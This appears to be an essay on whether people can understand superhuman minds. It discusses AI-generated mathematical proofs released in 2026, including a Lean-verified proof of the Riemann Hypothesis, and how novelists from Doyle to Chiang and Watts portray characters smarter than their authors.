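If you add up the odd numbers in order, starting from 1, you always get a square, such as 1 + 3 = 4 or 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. If the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², then adding the next one, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which is (*n* + 1)², so the pattern continues for ever. Anyone who knows some algebra can check this proof. You can see why the pattern holds by drawing a square of dots with *n* on each side. To make the next square, you need *n* dots along the top, *n* down one side and one for the corner, which add up to the next odd number.

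A computer can check a proof once mathematicians write it in a language such as Lean, in steps small enough for a short program called the kernel to test each one against the rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

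The kernel can confirm only the formal statement it is given. If a careless translator asked for a proof about every even number that is also odd, the kernel would accept a proof of almost any claim about such numbers, because none exist. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians asked.

### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from a model it had not made public. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every result came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

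*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. About 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Nobody had confirmed by then that the formal statements matched the original problems.

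Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports several reactions to the 700 AI mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expected some of the proofs without a Lean version to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the manuscripts were so badly written that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

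One proof in the release settles a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. It spared Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, several technical difficulties in his own research, but he told the Financial Times that he didn't know whether anyone understood it yet. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which summarises the interview, adds that nobody had yet verified the proof. If the result is correct, Kim could therefore build on it without knowing why it holds, much as doctors once prescribed aspirin without knowing how it worked.

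A confusing manuscript from a model is weak evidence of a superhuman idea, since human mathematicians also write unreadable papers. An expert who can't follow the manuscript may be reading an idea beyond human understanding, or an ordinary idea explained badly.

A computer check of a proof may not even confirm the paper released with it. In September the same company had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as a paper and a Lean proof. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that the two don't match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper. Reading the paper would therefore not explain how the checked proof works.

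OpenAI announced another result on 26 October, about Yang–Mills theory in physics, but withheld the 1,147-page proof until a committee of five physicists could be convinced it was correct.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann Hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero. If it is true, it limits how far the number of primes below any given number can differ from the expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's language model, had proved it. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no ordinary paper.

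The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked the proof within a day. The formal statement came from Lean's standard library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it long before. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted every step. The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

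At that point Alpöge did not fully understand the proof. In a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. He had also tried to produce a version in ordinary language. It ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he decided not to release it.

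A later result suits the sceptic less well. On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues, again with Claude, published a proof of the same main results in 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original's length. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo set out the central argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one of the proof's main ideas is to construct objects that are highly divisible yet limited in size. The simplest example of the conflict between these properties is that no whole number from 1 to 999 is divisible by 1,000.

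So the original length was a poor measure of how hard the idea is. Nearly all of it was unnecessary, and specialists could outline the argument within days, though an outline is less than full understanding. Two longer accounts in ordinary mathematical language run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI did much of the work on both, and at the start of December no independent person had reviewed either in full.

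The shortest account so far is Holtz's six-page *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), posted on 2 December, twelve days after Alpöge's announcement. Holtz derives the hypothesis from an average of a weighted sum over certain primes. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) praised the paper for making the heart of the discovery accessible at last. But Holtz states in her abstract that one of the bounds the argument needs is "not derived here", so a reader who wants the whole proof must find that part elsewhere.

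### How foreign the ideas were

In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. The neuroscientist Tony Zador, who says he isn't a mathematician, concludes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. He compares Claude's method to Deep Blue's brute-force search at chess. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it uses structures that people had built.

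If they are right, the proof resembles the deeper levels of the guessing game, where a stronger player takes more steps of a familiar kind. It would then be evidence that people can follow a mind that is faster and better read than they are, but it wouldn't show whether they could follow one that thinks in concepts they lack.

Alessandro Masullo had been working on the problem without AI, and his own 900-page draft proof became public hours after Alpöge's announcement. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, notes that the draft has gaps. If Masullo or others can fill them, an unaided person will have come close to finding a proof at the same time as the machine.

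Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton are much more pessimistic about machine proofs. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticising it, generalising it and absorbing it into their own work, and that human attention for this is scarce. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they call the October release industrial pollution because it separates solving problems from understanding them and produces more proofs than anyone can digest.

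Their paper appeared the day before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians began criticising, shortening and generalising the proof at once, which counts against the idea that a machine proof must remain a dead object. It is weaker evidence against the complaint about attention, because the Riemann Hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and hundreds of lesser results from October had to compete for whatever time was left. People could fail to understand most of what a greater mind discovers even if they could understand any single discovery.

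### What an unlearnable idea would look like

None of these cases has produced an idea that people demonstrably can't learn. People may still be able to learn the idea behind a move that surprised them, or understand a proof that nobody has had time to read.

Sceptics couldn't name a concept closed to humans, but we can point to the part of a machine that may hold one without understanding it. Suppose researchers extract a set of weights from a chess program, and every weaker program that trains on positions matching those weights gets better at new positions. That would show there is something general to learn. If grandmasters then studied the same positions for years, with good teachers and every explanation anyone could devise, and never improved, the researchers would have a strong candidate for an idea that machines can learn and people can't.

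They would still need to rule out simpler explanations. The grandmasters might be too set in their habits, in which case children who grew up with the idea might find it easy. The teachers, human or machine, might be bad at teaching people. And if no one could use the idea alone but a team could, Hanson would say that humanity understood it.

The test with weaker programs matters because a correct answer needn't contain an idea. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven pieces or fewer by working backwards from checkmate. In one of these positions, the winning side needs 549 moves to force mate. Strong players can make little sense of most of the moves in such endings, but there may be nothing to understand except that each one works.

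## How authors write minds greater than their own

A fictional detective can notice only what the novelist thought of noticing. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, characters can't be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author who knew how such a character would think would have to be that smart herself.

Vinge's Law applies to only one of the four tasks, portraying a greater-than-human mind, and only when readers expect to see that mind at work. Even then, an author has far more time and help than she gives her character, and most ways around the law depend on that advantage.

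### How authors get round it

Larry Niven, an American science fiction writer, has observed that a character can solve in seconds what the author took months to solve or compose. The novelist Dan Wells gave an example in *Characters Who Are Smarter Than You Are*, an episode of the podcast Writing Excuses. The heroine of his novel *Bluescreen* is a hacker who has to stop two gangs from shooting at each other, and he didn't want her to pick up a gun. Everybody in the book has a computer in their head, and he had already mentioned that advertisements pop up in front of people's eyes. It took him a few days to realize that she could blind the gang members with advertisements, but she thinks of it in seconds.

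If Wells spent two eight-hour days on the problem and his heroine took five seconds, she appears to think more than ten thousand times as fast as he does. That makes her a fair imitation of a weakly superhuman mind, but an author can't sustain the effect for long. Vinge's imaginary prisoner thinks a million times faster than his masters, so he does about 114 years of thinking in one hour of their time. A novelist could write out only a few moments of it.

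An author can also know the answer before she sets the puzzle. Suppose she wants a child prodigy to glance at 8,633 and name its two prime factors. She picks 89 and 97 and multiplies them, which takes a minute. Somebody who started with 8,633 and tried each prime in turn would need 24 divisions to find the first factor.

Finally, the author can declare that a plan works. Yudkowsky points out that in life there is a wide gap between an idea that seems great and one that succeeds. A plan with ten steps, each 90 per cent likely to go right, has only a 35 per cent chance of working. In a novel all ten steps can go right every time, which makes the planner look cleverer than anybody could be. In *Bluescreen*, Wells decided that the blinded gang members didn't go on firing and hit more people, though they might have.

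Yudkowsky described these methods in a series of Tumblr posts, which katydee (2014) recommended to LessWrong readers in *Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters*. He thinks the methods allow only a limited violation of Vinge's Law, because an author still has to put in some work to get any intelligence out. He thinks Hollywood's geniuses fail because film-makers try to depict genius "in a way that requires literally zero cognitive work". In the dialogue *Hero Licensing*, a character called Eliezer says he would have been less interested in writing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan novel, without his explicit thesis about what fiction gets wrong with intelligent characters. By contrast, the web novelist Wildbow looked at the guide and said he just did what felt natural, according to a comment under katydee's post.

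Authors can also borrow thoughts from other people. Mary Robinette Kowal, another of the novelists on the podcast, has trouble with arithmetic, yet the heroine of *The Calculating Stars* is a brilliant mathematician. The formula the heroine explains to Congress comes from a technical book on travel to Mars by the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. Kowal also leaves blanks in her manuscripts for experts to fill in. Yudkowsky published his Harry Potter novel in instalments, so he could draw on his readers' ideas. Readers tried to guess how Harry would get out of trouble in chapter 81, and came up with so many inventive answers that Yudkowsky worried his own would be an anticlimax.

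Vinge's Law is too strong as people usually word it, because an author can borrow a thought she couldn't have had herself. Since 2016, for example, a novelist has been able to give a fictional Go player AlphaGo's move 37, which no human player is known to have thought of first. She still couldn't write out the reasoning that led to the move, because AlphaGo produced no explanation in words. Any reasoning she invented would be a human's idea of why the move was good.

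### A deduction built backwards

Wells's favourite example of a well-made deduction comes from "The Red-Headed League", Arthur Conan Doyle's 1891 Sherlock Holmes story. A red-haired London pawnbroker tells Holmes that a society for red-headed men paid him £4 a week to sit in an office for four hours a day and copy out the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The society vanished after eight weeks. Holmes learns that the pawnbroker's assistant works for half the usual wages and is always going down to the cellar, supposedly to develop photographs.

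Holmes visits the shop, thumps the pavement with his stick and asks the assistant for directions. Afterwards he tells Watson he wanted to see the knees of the man's trousers. He walks round the corner and finds a bank. That night he waits in the vault and catches the assistant coming up through the floor.

An author could build the deduction by starting with the crime and asking at each stage what the criminals would need, though Doyle may not have worked this way.

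| What the author decides | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Thieves will tunnel into a bank vault | The arrest, at the end |
| They will dig from a cellar nearby | A bank round the corner from the shop |
| One of them has to work in the shop | An assistant who accepts half wages |
| Digging will ruin his trousers | Holmes's interest in the man's knees |
| The shopkeeper has to be out for hours every day | The absurd job with the encyclopaedia |

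The author works down the table, which is easy because anyone who thinks about tunnellers will soon realise that they need somewhere to dig. The reader works roughly up it, which is hard because each clue has other explanations. A man might accept half wages because he wants to learn the trade, or because he is hiding from the police. If each of four clues had five ordinary explanations, there would be 625 combinations. Holmes seems to have found the right one by searching through them all, but the author never had to consider the other 624.

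Much of the story's pleasure comes from checking that the tunnel explains the clues. Ruling out other explanations is harder. For example, a man who scrubs floors would also have stained knees. Holmes is right because Doyle wrote the tunnel into the story, as Vinge wrote the spies into "Bookworm, Run!".

Authors can adjust how far the character is ahead of the reader. Kowal sometimes writes her own brainstorming into an early scene, so that the reader watches the character try one way out after another. Once readers trust the character, Kowal brainstorms in private and lets the character jump to the answer. She also cuts steps in revision, so that the character reaches the answer a moment before the reader. Wells thinks readers have to be able to share in the cleverness, and he is disappointed by mysteries that depend on an offshore account nobody had mentioned.

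This kind of fairness is a problem when the mind is greater than ours. *larry niven on science fiction mysteries* (Kirtley, 2009) quotes Niven asking how a reader can anticipate the author if all the rules are strange. The killer might have used time travel or a newly invented device, or might be an alien with motives humans can't understand. Niven answers that an author can still set a fair puzzle, though with great difficulty.

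To set a fair puzzle for a superhuman character, an author has to tell the reader what is possible and then keep to those limits. But a strongly superhuman mind would be most impressive when it found a possibility that nobody had listed, which would make the puzzle unfair. If the author rules that out, the reader sees only a mind that solves a human puzzle very quickly.

### Stories that keep the mind out of sight

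Vinge advised authors to keep a superman offstage, or to show him only while he is young or in disguise. He cited Wilmar Shiras's *Children of the Atom* as an example of a young one. He added an option that Campbell had never mentioned, waiting until the superman is senile, and said that an episode of the television comedy *Quark* had done this very amusingly.

The first novel about a mind greater than its author's, Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder*, gives that mind to a child, Victor Stott, who is born with an enormous head. His father, a famous cricketer, had wanted a son without habits so that he could teach him to be a great player, and the narrator thinks this lack of habits makes Victor a genius. A landowner named Challis lets Victor use his library and warns him that people who can't appreciate his wisdom may resort to force. Victor does nothing about the warning, which leads to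 his death.

In his essay for Literary Hub, Chiang notes that Challis's secretary in the novel expects Victor either to die young or to become ordinary, because the idea of such a mind continuing to develop "is inconceivable". The secretary is talking about biology, but Chiang thinks the word describes Beresford's problem as a writer. Victor dies before he can do much, so Beresford never has to say what Victor would have done.

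Later authors often did the same. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Man Who Evolved" (1931) and John Taine's *Seeds of Life*, accelerated evolution turns a man into a genius who plans to conquer humankind, but each man dies or regresses before he can try.

Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935) puts off the ending for longer. John is a practical child. When he meets a bully he learns to fight, and after he interviews an industrialist he decides to get rich. He also finds others like himself, who prefer to hide. This explains why nobody has noticed them and why they have had little effect on the world, and it saves Stapledon from describing what they could achieve. When John and his companions found a community and the world's governments come to see it as a threat, they choose to die rather than fight. Chiang regards this as a return to convention.

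Stapledon takes one risk with John's mind when he has the boy announce, at five, that he has "finished number" and knows all there is in that game. This may sound like genius to a reader who knows little mathematics. A mathematician would find it odd, because four years before the book came out Kurt Gödel had proved that no consistent system of rules that a machine could follow settles every question about whole numbers. John may know something that Gödel missed, but it is much more likely that Stapledon didn't know enough mathematics. Once that occurs to a reader, she is thinking about Stapledon instead of John.

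In his one-page story "Answer" (1954), Fredric Brown gives a superhuman machine only one line, so it has no chance to seem stupid. Engineers connect the computers of 96 billion planets, and one of the engineers asks the new machine whether there is a God. It replies that now there is one, and a bolt of lightning kills the man who reaches for the switch. Readers accept that the machine is greater than they are because of its size and the lightning.

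### Vinge changes the physics

Vinge wanted to write about spaceships and galactic civilisations, but he believed greater minds would arrive long before either. He told an audience in 2012 that writers who left out the singularity would be in trouble with readers who thought it likely.

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vernor Vinge got round the problem of portraying greater minds by dividing the galaxy into zones with different physical laws. Near the galactic centre, hardly any intelligence is possible. Earth lies further out, in the Slow Zone, where people can think but true artificial intelligence can't exist. The next region has thinking machines and ships that travel faster than light. The greater minds, called Powers, live in the outermost region. Any civilisation that develops into a Power moves there, and nobody further in knows what it does.

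Most of the story happens where humans can follow it, but a few Powers affect the plot. One of them, Old One, builds a man called Pham Nuwen from the remains of a wrecked ship and uses him as its agent. A hostile Power called the Blight kills Old One, which forces information into Pham's head as it dies. Pham can then act on knowledge he can't explain. Vinge later described to Hanson a greater mind with extraordinary intuition, which would act on hunches much as Pham does. The humans' ship also carries a weapon that destroys the Blight by extending the Slow Zone outwards by thousands of light years, destroying thousands of civilisations as well. Neither the crew nor the reader learns how the weapon works.

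Vinge therefore applies Vingean uncertainty to fiction by showing a superior mind through its results. Readers know that Old One is formidable because of what it can make, and that the Blight is worse because it kills Old One. But the Blight appears directly more often than Old One does, and in those scenes it is easier to understand. It spreads propaganda, brainwashes populations, and turns a whole species of traders into its agents, all of which a human tyrant would do if he could. These actions are believable because they serve almost any ambition, but they aren't evidence of a mind beyond ours.

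In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge put much of his inventiveness into the Tines, doglike animals that are intelligent only in packs, with one mind to each pack. They have medieval technology and think about as well as people do. Vinge tells long stretches of the novel from their point of view, but never from that of the Powers, its superhuman intelligences. He was willing to imagine a very different mind from the inside, provided it wasn't greater than his own.

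### Charlie Gordon's progress reports

Other writers have tried the harder task of telling a story from inside a mind that becomes greater than their own. The best-known attempt is Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, a 1959 short story that he expanded into a novel in 1966. Charlie Gordon, a man with an intellectual disability, has an operation that makes him a genius for a few months. He narrates the story in progress reports for the scientists running the experiment.

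At the start of Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, Charlie can barely spell. He believes that the men he works with are his friends, although the reader can see from his own account that they are mocking him. The reader therefore begins as the greater mind, understanding Charlie's situation better than he does. Then his spelling improves, he works out what the men were doing, and soon he tells the reader things she didn't know. Keyes didn't have to write anything superhuman. He had to write badly at the beginning, which a skilled writer can do, and the speed of Charlie's improvement makes him seem more intelligent at his peak than the writing shows him to be.

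The scenes in *Flowers for Algernon* where Charlie's intelligence peaks are less remarkable. Ryan Berger's essay *The Rat Race* (Reactor, 2024) describes one in which Professor Nemur, who leads the project, explains his theory of what caused Charlie's disability. Charlie interrupts to ask about a researcher whose work on enzymes contradicts it. Nemur has never heard of him, because his paper came out days before in an Indian journal and nobody has translated it. Charlie is furious and decides that the scientists are frauds.

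Keyes invented both the enzyme theory and the objection to it, so readers can't tell whether Charlie is right, but they can see that he has read something Nemur hasn't. A commenter on Berger's essay complained that another novel of the period, George O. Smith's *The Fourth "R"*, confused accumulating facts with being able to make something of them. This scene comes close to doing the same. Charlie's one great discovery is that artificial gains in intelligence like his fade, and that larger gains fade faster. The book states this conclusion in plain words but leaves out the mathematics behind it.

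Berger thinks the novel has little to say about what such a breakthrough would mean for the world. He compares Charlie to the monster in a horror film, whose role is to reveal something about everyone else. He means this partly as praise, because he admires how Keyes shows clever people's contempt for the less clever. Readers can judge that portrayal from their own experience, which doesn't help them judge the enzymes.

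Thomas Disch's *Camp Concentration* also takes the form of a journal, kept by Louis Sacchetti, a poet in a prison where the authorities give inmates a drug that makes them brilliant and then kills them. Sacchetti later gets the drug too. Disch shows his growing intelligence mainly through arguments he keeps losing to a scientist, about art and whether life is worth living. Meanwhile, other prisoners have invented a language without words and used it to develop a machine that lets people exchange bodies. They do this out of Sacchetti's sight, so the novel doesn't show its most superhuman thinking, even though a genius narrates it.

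### Describing the shape of a thought

Chiang made his own attempt in his 1991 story "Understand". Its narrator, Leon Greco, receives an experimental hormone after an accident and becomes far more intelligent than his doctors expected. He runs away, steals more of the hormone and keeps improving. In his notes to the story, Chiang wrote that he had been thinking about the point where better memory and faster pattern recognition turn into a different way of thinking. In Vinge's terms, he wanted to take his narrator from weak superhumanity to strong.

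In *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction*, a study of how the genre portrays consciousness, Matthews (2023) thinks the crucial change is in Leon's awareness of his own mind. Leon finds ordinary language too restrictive, so he devises a better one. He can also watch his thoughts as they form. "I know precisely how I know, and my understanding is recursive," he says.

Chiang describes the form of Leon's thoughts and leaves out the content. We learn that Leon thinks quickly and clearly, and that he can see the patterns that connect separate subjects. But the story doesn't include a sentence of his new language, or a theory that a reader could use. Describing the form of the thoughts may be the most that any author can do to portray strong superhumanity.

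Chiang also gives Leon an equal, Reynolds, who has taken the same hormone. Reynolds wants to save the world, whereas Leon cares only about beauty and understanding. Their rivalry lets Chiang show Leon's intelligence without making ordinary people look foolish, which was a problem for Keyes. Readers can also follow the conflict, because wanting incompatible things is familiar however the two men think. Reynolds wins by destroying Leon's mind. Chiang later pointed out that authors often solve the problem of writing such a character by killing him, as he did in this story.

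In *Accelerando*, Charles Stross portrays greater minds by describing the equipment they think with. One character has grown up with implants and does half her thinking on processors outside her skull. Later in the book, people run as software and can send out millions of programs to think for them. Readers can picture this and conclude that these people must be far cleverer than themselves. But they can't tell from this what these people think, just as they can't tell from a computer's specifications what someone will write on it.

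In *Protector* (1973), Niven gives his greater minds very simple wants. Adults of the Pak, an alien species, turn into Protectors, which are brilliant and have an overwhelming instinct to defend their descendants. The novel opens from the viewpoint of a Protector named Phssthpok. Jo Walton, a novelist who reviewed the book for Reactor, thinks Niven's best characters are always aliens, perhaps because he has to make an effort to get into their way of thinking.

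Because a Protector's goal never changes, Niven can show Phssthpok planning without making him mysterious. The novel also suggests that Protectors have little free will, because they see the best course at once and must take it. In Slashdot's *Ladies and Gentlemen, Dr. Larry Niven*, Niven said the Pak have intelligence but not wisdom and are still too reflexive. An author can work out what an obsessive will do far more easily than what a wise being would do. Niven's portrayal is also a reasonable guess about some possible minds, if intelligence and final goals can vary separately, as Bostrom argues.

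### A lecturer and an interpreter

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem let a mind greater than a human's speak at length in *Golem XIV* (1981), a set of invented documents about an American military computer that loses interest in strategy and lectures to scientists instead. The book contains forewords by humans, instructions for people about to meet Golem, two of its lectures and an afterword. The instructions warn that Golem has no personality in any sense they would recognise, although it may behave as if it had one.

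The lecture form gives Lem an excuse whether readers find Golem easy or hard to follow, since Golem has to simplify for a human audience and a greater mind would be expected to be difficult. Its first lecture is about humanity, a subject its audience already knows. Golem tells them that evolution has been getting worse, since an alga lives directly on sunlight while an eagle has to hunt for its energy, and that living things are only a means for the genetic code to copy itself.

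These striking ideas came from Lem himself, who had already criticised evolution as an engineer might in *Summa Technologiae*, a book of essays he published under his own name in 1964. Golem is therefore a good example of Vinge's Law. Lem was original and had spent many years on these questions, so Golem seems to have thought more deeply than any one person could in an afternoon's lecture.

Golem also says that minds come in levels separated by gaps, and that a mind can't cross a gap without becoming something else. Golem eventually stops talking to people. A second computer in the book, Honest Annie, has developed further and doesn't talk to them at all. Lem may have thought silence the most realistic behaviour for a greater mind, but a reader can't tell Honest Annie's silence from a broken machine's.

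Siri Keeton, the narrator of Peter Watts's *Blindsight* (2006), had half his brain removed as a child. His job is to explain the work of enhanced minds to people who can't understand it. He doesn't fully understand it either, so he translates the outward signs and compares himself to the man in Searle's Chinese room. On a mission to meet aliens, he serves under a commander from a revived species of predator far cleverer than humans, on a ship run by an even cleverer machine.

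In Peter Watts's *Blindsight*, Siri's viewpoint suits the subject because he can report what his crewmates decide without being able to say why. His puzzlement seems natural because his job is to report what he doesn't understand. The aliens are intelligent but not conscious, so Watts doesn't have to imagine what it is like to be one, as Nagel tried to do with a bat.

Watts does show one superhuman feat in detail. Human eyes move in quick jumps, and the brain suppresses most of what they see during each jump. One of the aliens works this out and moves only while the eyes of the person in front of it are jumping, so the person doesn't see it. Readers can quickly understand this feat, though no human could perform it. Scientists had already studied this gap in human vision, so Watts could invent the feat by imagining a mind quick enough to exploit it.

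A reader commenting on Berger's essay says that Watts's *Blindsight* portrays an intelligence bent on survival at any cost, at the expense of empathy, and that an author could enhance many other kinds of intelligence. The point resembles Kelly's, and it applies to most of these stories. Keyes raises Charlie's ability to learn, and Chiang raises Leon's ability to see patterns, but neither character becomes much better at getting on with people. A greater mind that did might be the hardest to write, because readers are themselves experts in getting on with people.

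### Harris's reply to Campbell

James Wallace Harris, the blogger at Classics of Science Fiction who called Campbell's verdict silly, also gave examples of stories that he thinks anybody could imagine. In Greg Bear's *Darwin's Radio*, a virus causes mutations in unborn children, who grow up more intelligent and can communicate without speech. In the film *Gattaca*, people with carefully selected genes beat everyone else to the best jobs. Charlie Gordon learns languages and does a great deal of research, but gains only abilities that some humans already have.

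Harris argues that *Homo sapiens* was only slightly better than the Neanderthals and could do far more as a result, so to describe our successors we need only imagine slight improvements and work out their effects. He expects that every trait of future humans already exists in somebody, and mentions Stephen Wiltshire, an artist who can draw a city in detail from memory after one helicopter ride. He doubts that traits with no beginnings in people today, such as telepathy, will ever appear.

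An author who wants a character with Wiltshire's memory and a great mathematician's talent can study people who have one or the other. This is a good but partial answer to Campbell's letter. Campbell wrote that nobody could write a story about an amplified human, although Keyes had already written one.

Harris's examples mostly involve weak superhumanity or something milder. In Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain*, genetic engineers create people who don't have to sleep. Someone who is awake for 24 hours a day instead of 16 gets thirty years' worth of waking life in twenty years, an advantage that is easy to imagine. But when Kress expanded the story into a novel, she added children who are much cleverer still and who think in elaborate branching structures they call strings. She could describe the strings only from outside, as Chiang described Leon's patterns.

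The comparison with Neanderthals supports Campbell's view as much as Harris's. Suppose the difference between them and us really was slight. A Neanderthal storyteller could have imagined a cousin who spoke a little better and planned a little further ahead, but he would hardly have imagined algebra or life insurance. If small improvements have enormous effects, a novelist can easily imagine the improvement but has to write about its effects, which are harder to imagine.

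Harris seems to accept some of this. He says the transformed humans in Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* and *2001* are almost impossible to imagine, and he objects that they leave us little to speculate about realistically. He prefers to leave such beings out because he doesn't expect them to exist. He may be right about human evolution, but that doesn't help a novelist who wants to write about a strongly superhuman machine.

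He also points out that Campbell had published plenty of stories about greater minds, including A. E. van Vogt's *Slan*. Its hero is a boy when the book begins, and he has to hide what he is from the humans who hunt his kind. Both the child and the disguise are on Vinge's list of exceptions.

### What a reader can check

Even if nobody can write out a strongly superhuman mind's reasoning, a portrait of one can still convince readers. But neither the readers nor the author have met such a mind to compare it with, so the fact that readers are convinced doesn't show that the portrait is accurate.

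Readers can sometimes check a character's reasoning. A reader of "The Red-Headed League" can go back and find the clues, and a reader of *Bluescreen* can remember the advertisements. Either story convinces her that the character solved a problem she didn't solve. A good deduction works a little like a costly signal, because an author who can't construct one will find it hard to fake. But the signal is about the author, and even then it is somewhat misleading, because the reader sees the character's seconds of thought and not the author's days of work.

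More often, readers take somebody's word that a character is brilliant. Overthinking It (2009) discusses "transwarp beaming" in that year's *Star Trek* film, which puts people aboard a distant ship travelling faster than light. The audience already accepts that people in this world can beam from one place to another and has no idea which kinds of beaming are hard, so it sees this as a breakthrough only because the characters all call it one.

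Kowal uses the same method openly and with more care. Everybody in *The Calculating Stars* treats her heroine as the fastest mathematician alive, so Kowal can usually give just the heroine's answer. In the scene before Congress, the heroine explains only about a sixteenth of von Braun's formula, and capable people in the room can't follow her. Readers can't either, but they can compare her with her listeners. Amal El-Mohtar, who co-wrote a novella about rival time-travelling spies, gave her spy an air of constant confidence for much the same purpose.

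This kind of evidence is easy to spoil. Wells compares it to a horror film, where a monster that disappoints when it appears is worse than one the audience never sees. Overthinking It gives an example from *Stranger than Fiction*, a film about a supposedly great novelist. The audience hears some of her prose, in which the reviewer found neither Thomas Pynchon's wit nor J. D. Salinger's insight. The film would have done better to let the other characters admire her work without reading it aloud.

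Readers can notice when a supposed genius misses something obvious, at least in subjects they know, but they can't confirm that a portrait of genius succeeds. When the character does something they couldn't have done, they learn only that he is ahead of them, not by how much. A chess beginner who loses every game to both a club player and Kasparov can't tell from those games which of them is better. Similarly, a reader can't tell a character who is somewhat smarter than her from one who is smarter than everyone, unless the author says so.

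Critics with more knowledge can set a higher standard, as a mathematician can for John's remark about number, but nobody can set one above the level of the best human critic. When people call a portrait of a strongly superhuman mind convincing, they can mean that they detect no mistakes in it, that its effects on the other characters are believable, and that it makes them feel outclassed. A skilled author can achieve all of that with a portrait that is completely wrong.

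An accurate portrait of a greater mind might also fail to convince readers. Suppose a novelist had invented AlphaGo's move 37 in 2015, before AlphaGo played it and won, and given it to a fictional champion. Readers who played Go would probably have thought the champion didn't understand the game, and an editor who played might have asked the novelist to change the move.
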